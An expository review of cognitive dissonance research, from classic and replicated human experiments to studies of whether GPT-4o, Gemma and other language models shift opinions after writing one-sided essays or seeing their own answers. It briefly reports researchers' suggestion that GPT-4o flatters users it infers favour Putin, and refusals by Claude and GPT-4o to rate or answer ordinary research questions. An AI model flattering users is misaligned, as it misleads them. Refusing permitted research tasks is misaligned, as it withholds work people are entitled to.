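In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which explains the same ratings without assuming that participants felt any discomfort. If someone watches a man tell a stranger that some tasks were fun, the man's words reveal little about his opinion if he got $20 for saying them, but he probably meant at least some of it if he got only $1. Bem argued that the man reasons the same way about himself. He has no clear feeling to report when the interviewer asks about the tasks, so he considers what he said and why he said it. Bem described the experiment to other students and asked them to guess a participant's attitude. Like the original ratings, their guesses were higher for the man paid $1.

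That result shows that the inference is easy to make, though not that the participants made it. Psychologists then ran several experiments to decide between the theories, but supporters of each could usually explain the other side's results.

### An essay for an alcohol ban

Researchers later varied how free people were to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Dissonance* how choice came to be seen as necessary for the effect. Being ordered to argue a position gives a person an excuse for doing so, as a large payment does. Researchers also changed the task, usually to writing a short essay.

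A 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper is typical, though more careful than most. They surveyed students' opinions one to three weeks in advance and recruited only those who opposed an alcohol ban on campus. Ten students wrote in favour of the ban after being reminded that they could decline, ten wrote in favour of it on instruction, and ten freely wrote against it. The students who freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes more than the other two groups.

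*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) converts this result into an effect size $d$ of 2.40. If attitude change follows a bell curve, that means about 99% of the free-choice group changed more than the average student in the comparison groups. Few manipulations in psychology have effects this large. Meta-analyses of induced compliance had found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

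Those averages may also be too high. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 studies in which participants wrote an essay and researchers varied how much choice they had about it. The earlier studies averaged about 17 people per condition, and none was preregistered, meaning that no researchers had publicly fixed their analysis in advance. In a simple comparison of two groups of 17, a difference is significant only if $d$ reaches about 0.7. If journals mostly publish significant results, published studies this small will report large effects even when the real effect is small or absent.

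### Thirty-nine laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and their colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Journal reviewers approved the design and analysis plan before data collection began. In nearly all laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. Most students had rated the idea from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) at least a week before the experiment, among questions on other subjects.

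In the laboratory, students read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase and wanted arguments on both sides, but already had enough against and needed only arguments in favour. The students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which would supposedly go to the committee.

Before starting, each student called the experimenter over. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter told the student to begin. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter said that taking part was "completely up to you", waited for the student to agree aloud, and handed over a consent form to sign. A third group also had a free choice but wrote suggestions for topics that future committees should look into. The experimenter didn't know which of the students with a free choice were writing about tuition.

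Croyle and Cooper had no such neutral group. Arguing against the ban may have strengthened students' existing opposition to it, which would exaggerate any difference between them and the students who argued for it.

| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Attitude before | Attitude after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the increase, high choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay for the increase, low choice | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
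| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The last column covers only students who gave both ratings, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the two columns before it.

Writing in favour of the increase changed students' attitudes. Those in the high-choice group changed by 0.53 points more than students who wrote the neutral essay, an effect size of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.41). Comparing only the final ratings gives 0.26. The result varied little between laboratories, and it was similar whether Vaidis and colleagues used one question about tuition or the average of four.

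But few students came to believe what they had written. Their average rating after the essay was 2.60 on a scale with a midpoint of 5, so they still strongly opposed the increase, though slightly less than before. Nearly half of the raw change also appeared in the neutral group, who had not argued for the increase, so without that group the essay's effect would have seemed about twice as large. The neutral group had still read that a committee was considering an increase, which may have made the idea seem more reasonable. They also gave their second rating in a laboratory, while most had given their first online.

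Choice made no detectable difference. The two groups that argued for the increase changed by 1.00 and 0.97 points. The effect size for the difference between them was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.11, which excludes anything close to the averages in the older meta-analyses. Vaidis and colleagues had recruited enough students to have a 95% chance of finding all the predicted differences, even if the effect of choice was only 0.20.

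Earlier researchers usually dropped students who refused to write or who slipped in arguments for their own side. As in the 1959 experiment, dropping them can create an effect, because students with the strongest opinions are the most likely to rebel and the least likely to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis. When they dropped the rebels, who made up 11% of the high-choice group and 6% of the low-choice group, choice still had no significant effect.

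### Did the low-choice students feel free anyway?

Students in the low-choice group rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study dissonance, objected that this isn't low. If moderate freedom is enough to cause dissonance, both groups would have felt it, which would explain why both changed their views.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling instead of what the experimenter had told them. Of the students who argued for the increase, only those who reported high freedom brought their attitudes into line with their essays. Pauer and colleagues conclude that choice matters after all, and that the standard way of manipulating it may no longer work. Consent forms now stress that taking part is voluntary,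 so an experimenter's instruction may feel less like an order than it did in 1983.

The manipulation did raise felt freedom by about two points ($d$ = 0.77). If attitudes changed steadily with felt freedom, the groups' attitudes should have differed somewhat. The objection is therefore strongest if there is a threshold of felt freedom that most students in both groups had already crossed. Sleegers and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed whether such a threshold exists, and that the reanalysis assumes a steady relationship.

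Sleegers and colleagues also found nine earlier studies in which low-choice participants felt freer than their own did, and the original researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. But Sleegers and colleagues argue in the same article that such studies are too small to trust, so they can hardly rely on them to show that the effect survives at moderate levels of choice.

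Their better argument is that felt freedom was not randomly assigned. Students who hate the idea of higher fees will probably feel pushed into the task and keep their opinion, while those who mind less will feel freer and change their minds more easily. Felt freedom and attitude change would then go together even if neither affected the other. Students also rated their freedom after writing the essay and giving their opinion, so those who had become more favourable to the proposal might remember feeling freer. The reanalysis has the same weakness that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiments, because it sorts people by something that may reflect what they already thought. In the neutral group, students who felt freer moved less towards the increase, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

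If each point of felt freedom has the same effect on attitudes, the random assignment still sets a rough limit on that effect. The interval for the effect of choice extends to about 0.2 points of attitude change, and the manipulation raised felt freedom by two points. Each point of felt freedom could therefore add at most about 0.1 points of attitude change, or 0.8 points from one end of the nine-point scale to the other. A substantial difference between complete compulsion and complete freedom thus remains possible. But the replication does rule out the large effect that textbooks attribute to the usual reminder, "it's completely up to you".

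### Why would the essay work without choice?

Neither classic theory easily explains why the essay changes attitudes just as much when students are told to write it as when they choose to. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the essay's effect tends to support the core hypothesis of dissonance theory. Festinger's original version of that theory was about inconsistency, and others made choice central later. Students who argued for the increase reported more inner conflict than students in the neutral group (about 2.6 compared with 1.9 on a five-point scale) and slightly more discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception theory, which involves no such feelings.

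The students' discomfort is only weak evidence for dissonance, because arguing for something one dislikes may be unpleasant without the unpleasantness changing one's mind. In the high-choice group, students who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted while writing ended up less favourable to the increase, and controlling for these feelings did not reduce the effect of the essay. A defender of the theory could reply that students who changed their attitudes had relieved their discomfort and so remembered less of it, but then the theory would fit either a positive or a negative correlation between discomfort and attitude change.

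Janis and King's old explanation fits the results more easily. Someone who spends five minutes listing reasons for higher fees will have more such reasons in mind afterwards, whether or not the task was voluntary. Vaidis and colleagues call this self-persuasion and accept that they can't rule it out. Their experiment also can't separate the effect of producing arguments from the effect of encountering them, because no group read an essay by another student. The 0.31 therefore combines the effect of the arguments' content with any added effect of having produced them. Janis and King's comparison of speakers with listeners suggests that producing arguments persuades people more than hearing them, but Festinger and Carlsmith thought the evidence for this explanation was "not altogether conclusive".

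### Arguing a side drawn at random

Competitive debaters care a great deal about persuading people, whereas students who spend five minutes on an essay for a committee have little at stake. Tournament rules also assign debaters a side at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The 19 motions covered subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union and the regulation of large technology companies. After learning their side, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research. They filled in one survey just before the speeches and another just after the debate.

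In the surveys, debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true. For the motion on freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. Debaters also estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the other debates in that round, so their confidence in their own skill did not affect the answer. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side.

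For the two probability questions, honest answers paid best. If a debater reports a probability $r$, and $R$ is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the chance of winning a cash prize is

$$1-(R-r)^2$$

A debater who believes a statement is 60% likely to be true has a 76% chance of winning the prize if she reports 0.6. If she exaggerates to 0.8, her chance falls to 72%. The essay experiments had no such penalty for misreporting, so a student could adjust an answer to appear consistent without losing anything.

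Before anyone had made a speech, debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their assigned side and more confident that it had the stronger case. Both differences were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence from the charity question was weak. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their effects are about 21% as large as the average effect in laboratory studies, but on two of the three measures, debaters' answers differed more by assigned side than by their own political views.

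A prize ten times larger did not significantly reduce either gap. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about facts but just as much confidence in their side. None of the debaters had chosen their side, so these shifts, like those in the replication, don't depend on choice. They don't depend on speaking in public either, because they had already appeared after 15 minutes of preparation.

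The surveys after the debate bear on whether debaters are persuaded by an argument's content or by its being their own. By then both sides had listened to an hour of arguments for and against the motion, and debaters could list more arguments for the other side than before. If only content mattered, the two sides should have moved closer together, but the gaps stayed about the same size. However, debaters had put more thought into their own case than into the opposing arguments they heard. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to this uneven effort, which people fail to allow for when they judge which side is stronger.

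The debating and tuition experiments both find effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they use different comparisons. Schwardmann and colleagues compare people arguing for a motion with people arguing against it, so the gap combines two opposite shifts. If these are equal, each is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Vaidis and colleagues compare people arguing one side with a neutral group. Debaters may move less because they are used to arguing for things they don't believe, or because the prizes discourage them from stating a belief just to be consistent. The experiments also measure different outcomes, a belief about a survey result in the debating experiment and an attitude towards a policy in the tuition experiment.

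### Small first requests

A commitment can also be as slight as agreeing to a small favour. In a 1966 experiment, Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked the women to allow a two-hour visit by a team of men who would go through their cupboards and list the products. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call. Later meta-analyses of this "foot-in-the-door" technique found much smaller average effects, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.2 to 0.4. A common explanation is self-perception, in which people who have helped once start to see themselves as helpful. But these experiments count how many people agree to a request and usually don't measure what they value, so they are more relevant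 to a model's behaviour than to its stated values.

### A human benchmark

The best benchmark for models is the effect of the essay in the multi-laboratory replication. Students who spent a few minutes writing one-sided arguments against their own view then rated that view about half a point differently on a nine-point scale than students who wrote about something else, a $d$ of roughly 0.3. The half point is the more useful figure for models because their $d$ is easily inflated. A fair comparison also needs a neutral essay as a control and a topic on which the model starts with a clear opinion, as the students did.

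The effect of choice can't serve as a benchmark in the same way, because almost 5,000 students did not show it. Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o the essay task and tested whether its opinion moved further after a "free" choice. A model that shows this pattern may well have learned it from psychology textbooks, most of which describe it.

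## Does writing a one-sided essay change a model's later opinion?

Lehr and colleagues ran the closest language-model counterpart to the tuition fee experiment. They asked GPT-4o, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, to write essays praising or criticising Vladimir Putin. It rated Putin higher after praising him and lower after criticising him, and both shifts were larger when the prompt offered a choice of side. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025, and critics replied in the same journal that summer.

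### Two experiments on GPT-4o

In the first experiment, the researchers ran 150 conversations by hand on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with its memory feature switched off. In 50 of them, they told GPT-4o that they were preparing material for a future study and wanted an essay of about 600 words presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They said it could "freely choose which type of essay to write", but that they already had a few essays against him and needed more in favour. In another 50, they said the reverse, that they needed essays against him. In the last 50, which served as a control, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

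The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated, and that it should give its "true perceptions" of Putin and not base its answers on the previous task. It rated him from 1 to 7 on four questions: how good a leader he is, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. After each answer, the researchers replaced the question with the next one and ran the prompt again, so the context window held the essay but none of the other ratings.

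GPT-4o's numerical ratings sometimes didn't match its words. For example, it might call Putin "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, but rate him 3.5. The researchers scored the words and the numbers separately and averaged the two.

On the leadership question, GPT-4o rated Putin 3.9 on average after the statistics essay, 4.7 after an essay in his favour and 3.2 after an essay against him. It was instructed to disregard the essay before answering, but the essay was still in its context window.

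The second experiment tested whether choice mattered, using 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half repeated the free-choice prompts. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay it must write and added a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin". The statistics essay also had free-choice and ordered versions, which shows the effect of the wording change when the essay is not about Putin.

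Ratings of Putin had varied between accounts and from day to day in earlier trials, so the researchers ran one conversation from every condition in the same account on the same day before starting the next set. They publicly registered their plan before collecting these data. For the first experiment, they registered after collecting the data but before looking at them.

### Three-quarters of the shift needs no choice

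Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score. A score of zero is the average across all 900 conversations, and one unit is one standard deviation.

| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

A direct comparison of the two columns is slightly misleading, because ratings were also 0.105 higher with the free wording after the statistics essay. That difference may be chance, but it makes the effect of choice look too large for essays in Putin's favour and too small for essays against him. The remedy is to measure each essay's shift from the control with the same wording, and then compare the shifts:

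$$\text{choice effect}=(E_{\text{free}}-N_{\text{free}})-(E_{\text{ordered}}-N_{\text{ordered}})$$

Here $E$ is the score after an essay about Putin and $N$ is the score after the neutral essay. For essays in his favour, the shift is 1.236 with the free wording and 0.946 with the order, so the choice effect is 0.290. For essays against him, the shifts are −1.086 and −0.813, so the choice effect is −0.273. Both choice effects are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.005).

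Ordered essays therefore shifted GPT-4o's opinion about 77% as much as "chosen" ones in Putin's favour, and about 75% as much against him. Lehr and colleagues call a shift without choice atypical of people, but students also showed one in the 39-laboratory replication. Sleegers and colleagues, who took part in that replication, call it "(mostly) failed". GPT-4o thus resembles those students in shifting without choice, but its additional shift with choice fits the textbook account of people better than it fits the students' results.

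### The shift in points

On the original seven-point scales, the averages were as follows. Each cell gives the ordered essay first and the "chosen" one second.

| Question | Statistics essay | In favour of Putin | Against Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.72 / 3.83 | 4.22 / 4.55 | 3.24 / 3.10 |
| Impact on Russia | 2.84 / 2.85 | 3.82 / 4.37 | 2.28 / 2.29 |
| Economic effectiveness | 4.33 / 4.35 | 5.13 / 5.18 | 4.19 / 3.92 |
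| Vision | 5.11 / 5.18 | 5.19 / 5.27 | 4.48 / 4.50 |

*Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a news article from Harvard, where two of the researchers work, reports that writing "chosen" essays for and against Putin left the model's ratings of him 1.5 points apart on leadership and two points apart on his impact on Russia. After ordered essays, the gaps were 1.0 and 1.5 points, so choice widened each by about half a point. Choice widened the gap on economic policy by 0.3 points and barely changed the gap on vision.

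On some questions, most of the choice effect came from one of the two essays. GPT-4o's initial view of Putin's impact on Russia was negative, and choice increased the effect of the pro-Putin essay by 0.54 points but that of the anti-Putin essay by only 0.01. Its initial view of his economic policies was slightly positive, and choice increased the effect of the anti-Putin essay by 0.30 points but that of the pro-Putin essay by only 0.02. Its initial view of his leadership was near neutral, and choice increased the effects of the two essays by 0.21 and 0.26 points.

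This is roughly what dissonance theory predicts, since arguing freely for what one already thinks creates no conflict. But it could also happen because ratings have more room to move away from where they started. After an ordered essay in Putin's favour, the economic ratings were already clustered closely around 5.1, so a stronger push in the same direction may not have moved them much further. The vision question doesn't fit the dissonance pattern. GPT-4o rated Putin as fairly visionary, so a freely chosen essay against him should have moved that rating more than an ordered one, but it did not. Four questions about one man are too few to decide between these explanations.

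### Why the effect sizes are so large

For "chosen" essays, Lehr and colleagues report an effect size $d$ of 4.18 between the ratings after praise and after criticism. They call effects of this size enormous and say research on people does not produce them. The essay's effect in the human replication was 0.31, which, taken at face value, would make GPT-4o more than ten times as easily swayed as a student.

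The two figures differ partly because they measure different comparisons. The 4.18 is the distance between two groups that moved in opposite directions, whereas the students' 0.31 is the distance from a neutral group. GPT-4o's distance from the neutral essay group is 2.75 for praise and 1.83 for criticism.

The larger problem is that answers vary little across repeated runs of one model. The students' effect size of 0.31 is a difference of about half a point divided by a spread of about 1.7 points. GPT-4o's leadership ratings had a spread of only about half a point, so the same shift would give an effect size more than three times as large.

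The effect size $d$ can be very large when a model's answers barely vary, as in one of the small trials that Lehr and colleagues ran beforehand. Ratings of Putin's impact on Russia differed by 2.4 points between essays for and against him when the model was told which side to take, and by 2.9 points when it "chose". The gap grew by only about a fifth, but $d$ more than tripled, from 5.9 to 18.8, because answers in the free-choice condition hardly varied, as the researchers point out. In another trial, with essays on the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, $d$ could not be calculated because the ratings did not vary at all within each condition: all 15 after a "chosen" favourable essay were exactly 5, and all ten after the neutral essay were exactly 4. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also reports a very large $d$, 8.8, for GPT-4o's tendency to favour itself over a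 rival model when it assigns positive and negative words.

It is fairer to compare the shifts as percentages of each scale's length. Students who freely argued for higher tuition fees moved 0.53 points further than the neutral group on a scale from 1 to 9, or about 7% of its length. Averaged over the four questions, GPT-4o's "chosen" essays moved it 0.79 points in Putin's favour and 0.60 points against him on a scale from 1 to 7, or 13% and 10%. GPT-4o therefore moved about one and a half to two times as far as the students. Even this comparison somewhat favours a larger shift in GPT-4o, because the students had strong views about their own fees and GPT-4o had mild views about Putin.

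Nine hundred conversations give a precise estimate of how one version of one model responds to a handful of prompts in a particular fortnight. They are a weaker basis for generalizing than a sample of nine hundred students, whose results would probably hold for other students like them. Even the same model can respond differently within days. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, GPT-4o's rate of utilitarian answers fell from 30% to 14% when the researcher sent it the same prompt nine days later. Lehr and colleagues collected every condition on the same day, which protects the comparison between conditions from such changes but doesn't show whether the result would be the same a month later or with another politician.

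### Were the "chosen" essays better?

If the free-choice prompt led GPT-4o to write more persuasive essays, content alone could explain the choice effect. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin. Claude estimated the writer's opinion of Putin and rated how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find it. They had wanted to ask how persuasive the essays were, but Claude consistently refused to call any pro-Putin essay persuasive.

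The essays differed slightly depending on the prompt. Those in Putin's favour scored 6.41 for positivity when the prompt offered a free choice and 6.28 when it gave an order. But adjusting for all four ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice, which widened the gap between the two kinds of essay by 0.563 units before the adjustment and 0.528 after it.

This makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about the essays' content. Average clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every condition, so the clarity rating could barely distinguish one essay from another, and none of the four ratings measured which arguments an essay used. An essay about wages and pensions might affect the answer to the economic question more than one about national pride, even if Claude gives both the same ratings.

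Claude's ratings also rule out the artifact that Chen and Risen identified in free-choice experiments on people. GPT-4o always "chose" the side the researchers had hinted at. The 150 "chosen" pro-Putin essays averaged 6.55 on the writer's apparent opinion of Putin, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and a single hostile essay would have produced a larger standard deviation. GPT-4o's existing preferences therefore could not have determined which group a conversation ended up in.

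### What else changed with the prompt

The free and ordered prompts differ in more than how much choice they give the model. The free version mentions both sides, explains why the researchers need one of them and is phrased as a polite request. The ordered version gives no reason and ends with "I insist". Any of these differences could affect how the model treats the essay afterwards.

In the last of twelve pilot studies, Lehr and colleagues compared the usual command to write an essay with a prompt saying that GPT-4o had been randomly assigned its side. They used the API, the model's interface for software, instead of the website, and ran about 20 conversations per condition. Giving GPT-4o a choice widened the gap in its later opinion between essays for and against Putin by 0.91 units compared with the command, but by only 0.52 compared with random assignment. Random assignment leaves no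 more choice than a command does, so some of the effect may come from the command's insistent tone. With samples this small, though, the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

In one version of the same pilot, the researchers asked GPT-4o after the essay to confirm that it had or hadn't chosen freely. In the free condition, it often replied that it had had no choice, which was reasonable because the researchers had steered it. Choice still widened the gap by 0.94 units, about as much as without the question, although the researchers had expected such replies to weaken the effect. The effect of the free wording evidently didn't depend on the model agreeing that it had been free.

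The choice effect depended more on the details of the experiment than is apparent from the published averages. According to the researchers' summary, seven of the twelve pilots found a significant choice effect, while the essays themselves had large effects in all twelve. The Harvard article says that essays on El-Sisi and the Chinese president Xi Jinping confirmed the result, but the first attempt with Xi found almost no choice effect. In direct comparisons, "chosen" essays moved ratings at most 0.13 points further than ordered ones, and none of the tests of choice was significant.

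The researchers found a choice effect for Xi only when they also asked GPT-4o to confirm that it had, or had not, been free to choose. The added question seems to have produced this effect mainly by reducing the influence of the ordered essays. An ordered essay against Xi lowered his rating, compared with the neutral essay, by 1.85 points without the question and 0.93 with it. For a "chosen" essay, the reduction was 2.05 points without the question and 1.40 with it. The El-Sisi trial also included the question. After a favourable essay, his average rating was 5.00 with choice and 4.27 without, but choice made no significant difference after a critical essay.

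The size of the choice effect also depended on the instruction to ignore the essay. In a pilot without it, choice widened the gap between essays for and against Putin by 0.26 units, which was not quite significant. In the next pilot, which included the instruction, choice widened the gap by 0.87 units. Lehr and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats a demand for a positive essay as a sign that the user likes Putin, and then flatters the user. They think this flattery is stronger when the essay is ordered, and that asking for the model's true perceptions would remove it. The model might equally be better at disregarding an essay it was ordered to write.

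The researchers used this wording in the main studies because it had shown the effect more clearly. That is acceptable, and they reported all twelve pilots. Registering the plan in advance kept them from choosing an analysis to fit the data, and with 900 conversations, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance for these prompts. But the result can't show how common the effect is across the many other ways of offering or withholding a choice.

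In the API pilot, GPT-4o refused to answer at least one question about Putin in all 20 conversations where it had first been ordered to write an essay on statistics, and it always refused to rate his leadership. It was much more willing to answer after writing essays about Putin. In that setting, the essay affected whether the model stated an opinion as well as which opinion it stated.

### The exchange in PNAS

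In August 2025, Cummins, Elson and Hussey objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that these results could be explained without assuming the model has a self. They repeated the first Putin experiment three times with one change. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, as before, but in others the user's message contained it. They ran one version on the website, one through the API, and one with the whole exchange in a single message, where each part was labelled with its writer.

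Ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in every version, whether the model or the user supplied it. This is good evidence for a content effect, which Lehr and colleagues could not separate from an ownership effect because GPT-4o wrote every essay in their experiments. Content effects also appear in other models. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that arguments in the prompt reversed several models' political answers, although Mistral kept its position on a few subjects, including pornography and teaching religion in schools. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that some neutral or negative opinions became positive after a model read arguments for one side.

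Some models do register the markers that show who wrote each message, so the letter's further claim, that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's because both end up in the context window, is too strong. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's earlier answer influenced it much less when they attributed the answer to another model. Even if opinions shift in every condition, there could still be an ownership effect, because the shifts may differ in size. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes text attributed to the user an awkward comparison for text attributed to the model.

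The new experiments don't test whether choice matters. They are variations on the first Putin study, in which every prompt offered a free choice, and Cummins and colleagues did not compare that wording with an order. Evidence that the essay's content has an effect is not evidence against an effect of choice. In the second Putin study, content accounted for most of the shift and choice for some of the rest.

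Cummins and colleagues' theoretical objection is better. Lehr and colleagues had considered a "context window hypothesis", in which positive text about Putin makes later text about him more positive, and argued that it could not explain why choice mattered. Cummins and colleagues reply that this isn't a rival hypothesis, because everything a model does within a conversation works through the context window. The offer of a free choice is also in the window, and small changes in a prompt often alter a model's answers unexpectedly. Lehr and colleagues meant something narrower, that the essay's tone carries over by itself. Their second study is evidence that this doesn't fully explain the result, but it doesn't rule out any explanation in which the model responds to the wording of the request.

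The largest claim in the original paper is that an effect of choice "logically implies" an agent that does the choosing, at least as a point of reference in the model's processing. This does not follow, because the researchers varied sentences in a prompt, and a trivial program that exaggerated its rating whenever it read the words "freely choose" would show the same effect. Evidence for something more like a self would have to be more specific, such as finding that the free-choice wording matters when the model wrote the essay but not when the model is told that another writer freely chose to write the same text. Neither side's published description includes that test.

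In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated the model as human. They point out that their original paper described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and said that the results do not indicate sentience. The paper does say this, and suggests that the effects most likely reflect "a kind of emergent mimicry". The abstract of the reply also says that new data "invalidate" the critics' evidentiary claim, but it does not describe the data or give figures. If the data show that GPT-4o's own essays shift its opinion more than a user's essays do, they would establish an ownership effect, but they would not show that the effect depends on choice.

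The two sides also disagree over the word "dissonance". The title of the January 2025 preprint used "cognitive consistency", which covers several theories, and the PNAS version replaced it with "cognitive dissonance". The experiments give no reason to prefer dissonance theory to self-perception theory, since both give choice a role and the researchers measured nothing comparable to discomfort.

### Later models

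No one seems to have published a rerun of the Putin design on a model from 2026, so it isn't known whether current models show the choice effect. They are more likely to show the content effect. When Geng and colleagues had another model try to persuade GPT-5 by giving it relevant information, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which includes 19 models trained to follow instructions, finds that models' own earlier answers influence their answers to different questions. The effects of attribution may be fading, though. Wang and Koch found that presenting a position as the model's own earlier judgment influenced newer models much less than it did GPT-4o.

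A rerun would also have to account for the psychology literature in models' training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes classic effects that appear only when the prompt names the experiment. The Putin prompts named no experiment, but their offer of a free choice is standard wording in dissonance research and may have appeared many times in a model's training data.

The closest later test used a different task and an older model, Google's Gemma 2 from 2024. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had the model play invented people in classic dissonance experiments, including the peg-turning experiment, with a $5 payment for praising the task. Some characters followed a script based on a theory. The dissonance script had the model list the character's attitudes and beliefs, look for a conflict with the situation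 and, if the conflict mattered, choose a way to resolve it. The resolution then went into the character's memory.

Characters with a script changed their attitudes as the theories predict, but characters without one never did in any of the experiments. The success of the scripts is weak evidence about how models behave, because the scripts included instructions to look for inconsistencies and remove them, and Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until the expected effects were stable. The lack of change without a script is more interesting, since GPT-4o changed its ratings of Putin without one. However, the simulation used a different model and measured the attitudes of a character, not the model's own. Telling a stranger that some pegs were fun also puts much less argument into the context window than writing a 600-word essay does.

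## Does a model grow more confident in an option because it chose it?

Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test for choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because one has already picked it. Answering such a question leaves only a single letter in the context window, whereas an essay about Putin leaves some 600 words of argument that might themselves sway a reader. The questions were factual, so the study measured how sure a model is of an answer, not how much it likes or approves of something.

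### The same question twice

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered questions such as "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak?", choosing between 16.8 and 25.3. The wrong option always differed from the right one by 50%, which made the questions hard enough that the model got about three-quarters of them right.

Gemma then saw the conversation again with a new message at the end. Its first answer was either visible ("My answer is b") or replaced by "xx". The new message described a second language model trained on the same data, with its accuracy (such as 70%) and its answer (such as a). Gemma could keep its own answer or change it. The researchers invented the second model and made its advice agree with Gemma's first answer, contradict it, or read "xx". They set its accuracy at six levels from 50% to 100%. Each of 2,000 questions went through all 36 combinations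 of answer visibility, advice and accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues read Gemma's confidence from its answer probabilities, much as Wang and Koch did with ratings, but first divided the model's scores for the two letters, $x_a$ and $x_b$, by a constant $\tau$. Its confidence in a is

$$\text{confidence}_a=\frac{e^{x_a/\tau}}{e^{x_a/\tau}+e^{x_b/\tau}}$$

The divisor $\tau$ corrects for overconfidence in the raw scores. The researchers chose the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions, so that answers with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. For this model, $\tau$ was 3.3. If a's score is 3.3 points higher than b's, dividing by $\tau$ lowers the confidence in a from 96% to 73%. The researchers then tracked confidence in whichever option the model had picked first, even if it later switched.

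### What seeing the answer does

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It changed visible answers only after contrary advice. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed roughly one in eight hidden answers, as estimated from the published averages.

Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, most clearly in the trials without advice. Gemma had no new information in those trials, because its first answer came from the same weights it was using again, so its confidence should not have changed. Confidence ended up 0.210 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible, compared with an average error of 0.001 when it was hidden.

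Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiments doesn't apply here, since the same first answers appear in both conditions.

The 0.21 may not measure confidence. The second reading is the probability that the model writes "b" after the words "My final answer is:". Anything that makes the model more likely to repeat itself will raise that probability, whether or not it now treats b as more likely to be correct. The correction with $\tau$ doesn't help, since the researchers fitted it to first answers. The rise in confidence and the drop in changed answers also don't confirm each other, because both come from the same probabilities.

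### Copying, context and authorship

The simplest way for Gemma to repeat an answer would be to copy the earlier letter without reading the question. To test for this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a task it never gets wrong, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted errors but only 8.8% of its own correct answers, so it was reading the question. But it kept about a quarter of the errors, even though a wrong letter is easiest to override when the question is easy. The visible letter might influence Gemma more when it is unsure of a latitude.

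Gemma changed fewer answers when it could see its own, even when the facts it needed were also in its context window. The researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden. The effect therefore doesn't seem to arise only because Gemma gives more weight to text in its context window than to what it recalls from its weights.

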